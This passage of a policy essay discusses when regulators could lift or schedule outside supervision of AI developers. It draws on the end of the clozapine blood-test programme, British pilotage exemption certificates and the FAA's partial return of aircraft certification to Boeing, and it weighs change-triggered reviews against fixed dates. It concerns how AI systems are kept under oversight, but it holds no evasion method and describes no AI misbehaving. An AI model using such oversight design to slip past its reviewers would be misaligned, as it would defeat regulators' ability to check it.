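Clozapine can still cause severe neutropenia, but the evidence showed that this mostly happens in the first months of treatment, so years of monthly reports on established patients were preventing little harm. Doctors had also learned to do the tests without a central programme forcing them to. Meanwhile, a late report could stop a pharmacy from supplying the drug, and patients who suddenly go without clozapine can relapse badly.

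The FDA's test was whether the drug's benefits would still outweigh its risks without the programme. The agency kept its strongest warning on the label and still recommends the blood tests. But it no longer has a central record of results, so it will have to rely more on doctors' voluntary reports to find out whether ending the programme was a mistake.

This test would suit an AI supervisor whose work had become routine. If, for two years, a developer's own staff had caught every serious alarm before the supervisor did, the regulator could remove the supervisor and keep the alarms. The test would work poorly for a new model, because the case for ending the clozapine programme rested on decades of patients taking the same drug.

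#### Experienced masters can do without a pilot

Ports can exempt individual officers from the requirement to take a pilot while keeping it for everyone else. Under Britain's Pilotage Act 1987, a ship's master or another deck officer can apply for a pilotage exemption certificate. The harbour authority must grant it if the applicant has enough skill, experience and local knowledge to pilot the ship. Ports often check this with an examination and a set number of trips. The certificates suit ferry captains, who may enter the same harbour several times a day.

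The applicant bears the burden of proof, but the harbour authority's requirements must not be unduly onerous given the harbour's dangers, or stricter than those for a new pilot. Without these limits, a port that earned money from its pilots could keep raising the standard so that nobody passed.

A certificate covers named ships and areas and must be renewed at least once a year. A captain who moves from a ferry to a much larger tanker cannot rely on experience with the ferry. An AI exemption could likewise cover one developer, one family of models and one kind of use, and end if the developer gave the model new abilities, such as internet access.

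#### Boeing got half of its authority back

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees carry out some official checks on the company's own aircraft. Those employees used to issue the airworthiness certificate that each new plane needs before delivery. The FAA took that job back for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults.

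In September 2025 the FAA returned part of the authority to Boeing, and the two began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA made the decision after reviewing Boeing's production and becoming confident in its quality, but did not announce a numerical pass mark. The agency could therefore use its judgment, but Boeing had no exact target and outsiders could not easily check the decision.

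Having Boeing and the FAA pass planes in alternating weeks is useful because the FAA can compare Boeing's results with those of its own inspectors. If Boeing's weeks produced more faults, the FAA would find out before it had returned all of the authority to pass planes to Boeing. An AI regulator could make a similar comparison by letting a developer run every second test without the outside operator.

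The years of FAA control also show the limits of a final check. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. The FAA was issuing every new MAX's certificate when that plane left the factory, but its inspectors had not found the fault. The FAA said the new arrangement would let inspectors spend more time watching planes being built, when they are more likely to notice missing bolts.

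### Eleven leading models before the first review

American drug safety programmes like the one for clozapine have fixed review dates. The manufacturer must submit its first assessment within 18 months of the programme's approval. That is reasonable for a drug, because the molecule does not change in that time.

AI models change quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI ranks them on an index of overall capability, and in its 2026 data a model that reached the top stayed there for a median of about seven weeks.

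78 weeks ÷ 7 weeks per model ≈ 11 models

The leading model could therefore change about eleven times before the first review, and three or four times even during the shorter six-month wait in Article 52.

The figure of eleven changes is only a rough estimate, because it relies on a median, which a few long stays at the top may barely affect. If five models led for 5, 6, 7, 14 and 23 weeks, the median would be 7 weeks but the average would be 11, which gives about seven changes in 78 weeks. The lead also passes between companies, so a single developer would probably replace its own best model less often. Even with only three replacements, the review would examine a model three generations newer than the one the regulator had ruled on.

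More frequent reviews would help but could still come at the wrong time. One quarterly review might take place the week before a major release and miss it, while another might repeat earlier work on a model that had not changed. Starting a review when the system changes focuses the work on the new risk. The trigger could be a new model, a large amount of further training, access to new tools, or the removal of a safeguard.

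The regulator would have to sort these changes because it could not fully review all of them. Suppose a developer makes 12 notable changes a year and a full review takes six people four months.

| Approach | Yearly work for one developer | Developers that 36 staff could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of every change | 24 full-time staff | 1 |
| Two people screen each change for a week, and 3 changes go to full review | About 6.5 full-time staff | 5 |

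Screening makes the workload manageable, but a hurried official may dismiss an important change. The regulator could fully review a random sample of the dismissed changes, as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution readings. It should also keep a fixed date for reassessment, because some risks grow even when the model stays the same. Criminals may find a new use for an old model, or hospitals may come to depend on it.

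### Whether a developer could ever settle

The objection to review triggered by changes is that a developer that releases something every month would always be under review or about to be. It could not promise customers that a service would be available next quarter, and its safety staff might spend more time answering the regulator than monitoring the model.

Worse, it might delay improvements. The AI Act already creates a similar incentive. For most systems on the market before the new dates, its high-risk requirements will apply only if their designs change significantly afterwards. A company can avoid the requirements by keeping an old design, even if a new one would be safer.

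A partial solution is to approve some changes in advance. The Act's definition of a "substantial modification" excludes changes that the developer planned for in its first assessment. An order requiring an outside operator could do the same by listing routine updates that need no new review. Developers could also make urgent security repairs immediately and have them reviewed afterwards, because delaying the fix for a known vulnerability would defeat the purpose of the requirement.

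The regulator can also tie reviews to the problem that led it to impose the requirement. If the developer's staff were not competent, a new model does not make them less competent, so the regulator can review them on a slower schedule and release the developer from the requirement after a long period of good work, as the NRC did at Fort Calhoun. If the problem was the model, the regulator should review every substantial new version.

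That would let a developer regain control of its ordinary service, but it would still need permission to give a new model internet access. A developer that replaces its model every few weeks is choosing to keep changing what the regulator has to judge. Developers that would find even this arrangement too unsettled could go longer between reviews by changing their models less often.
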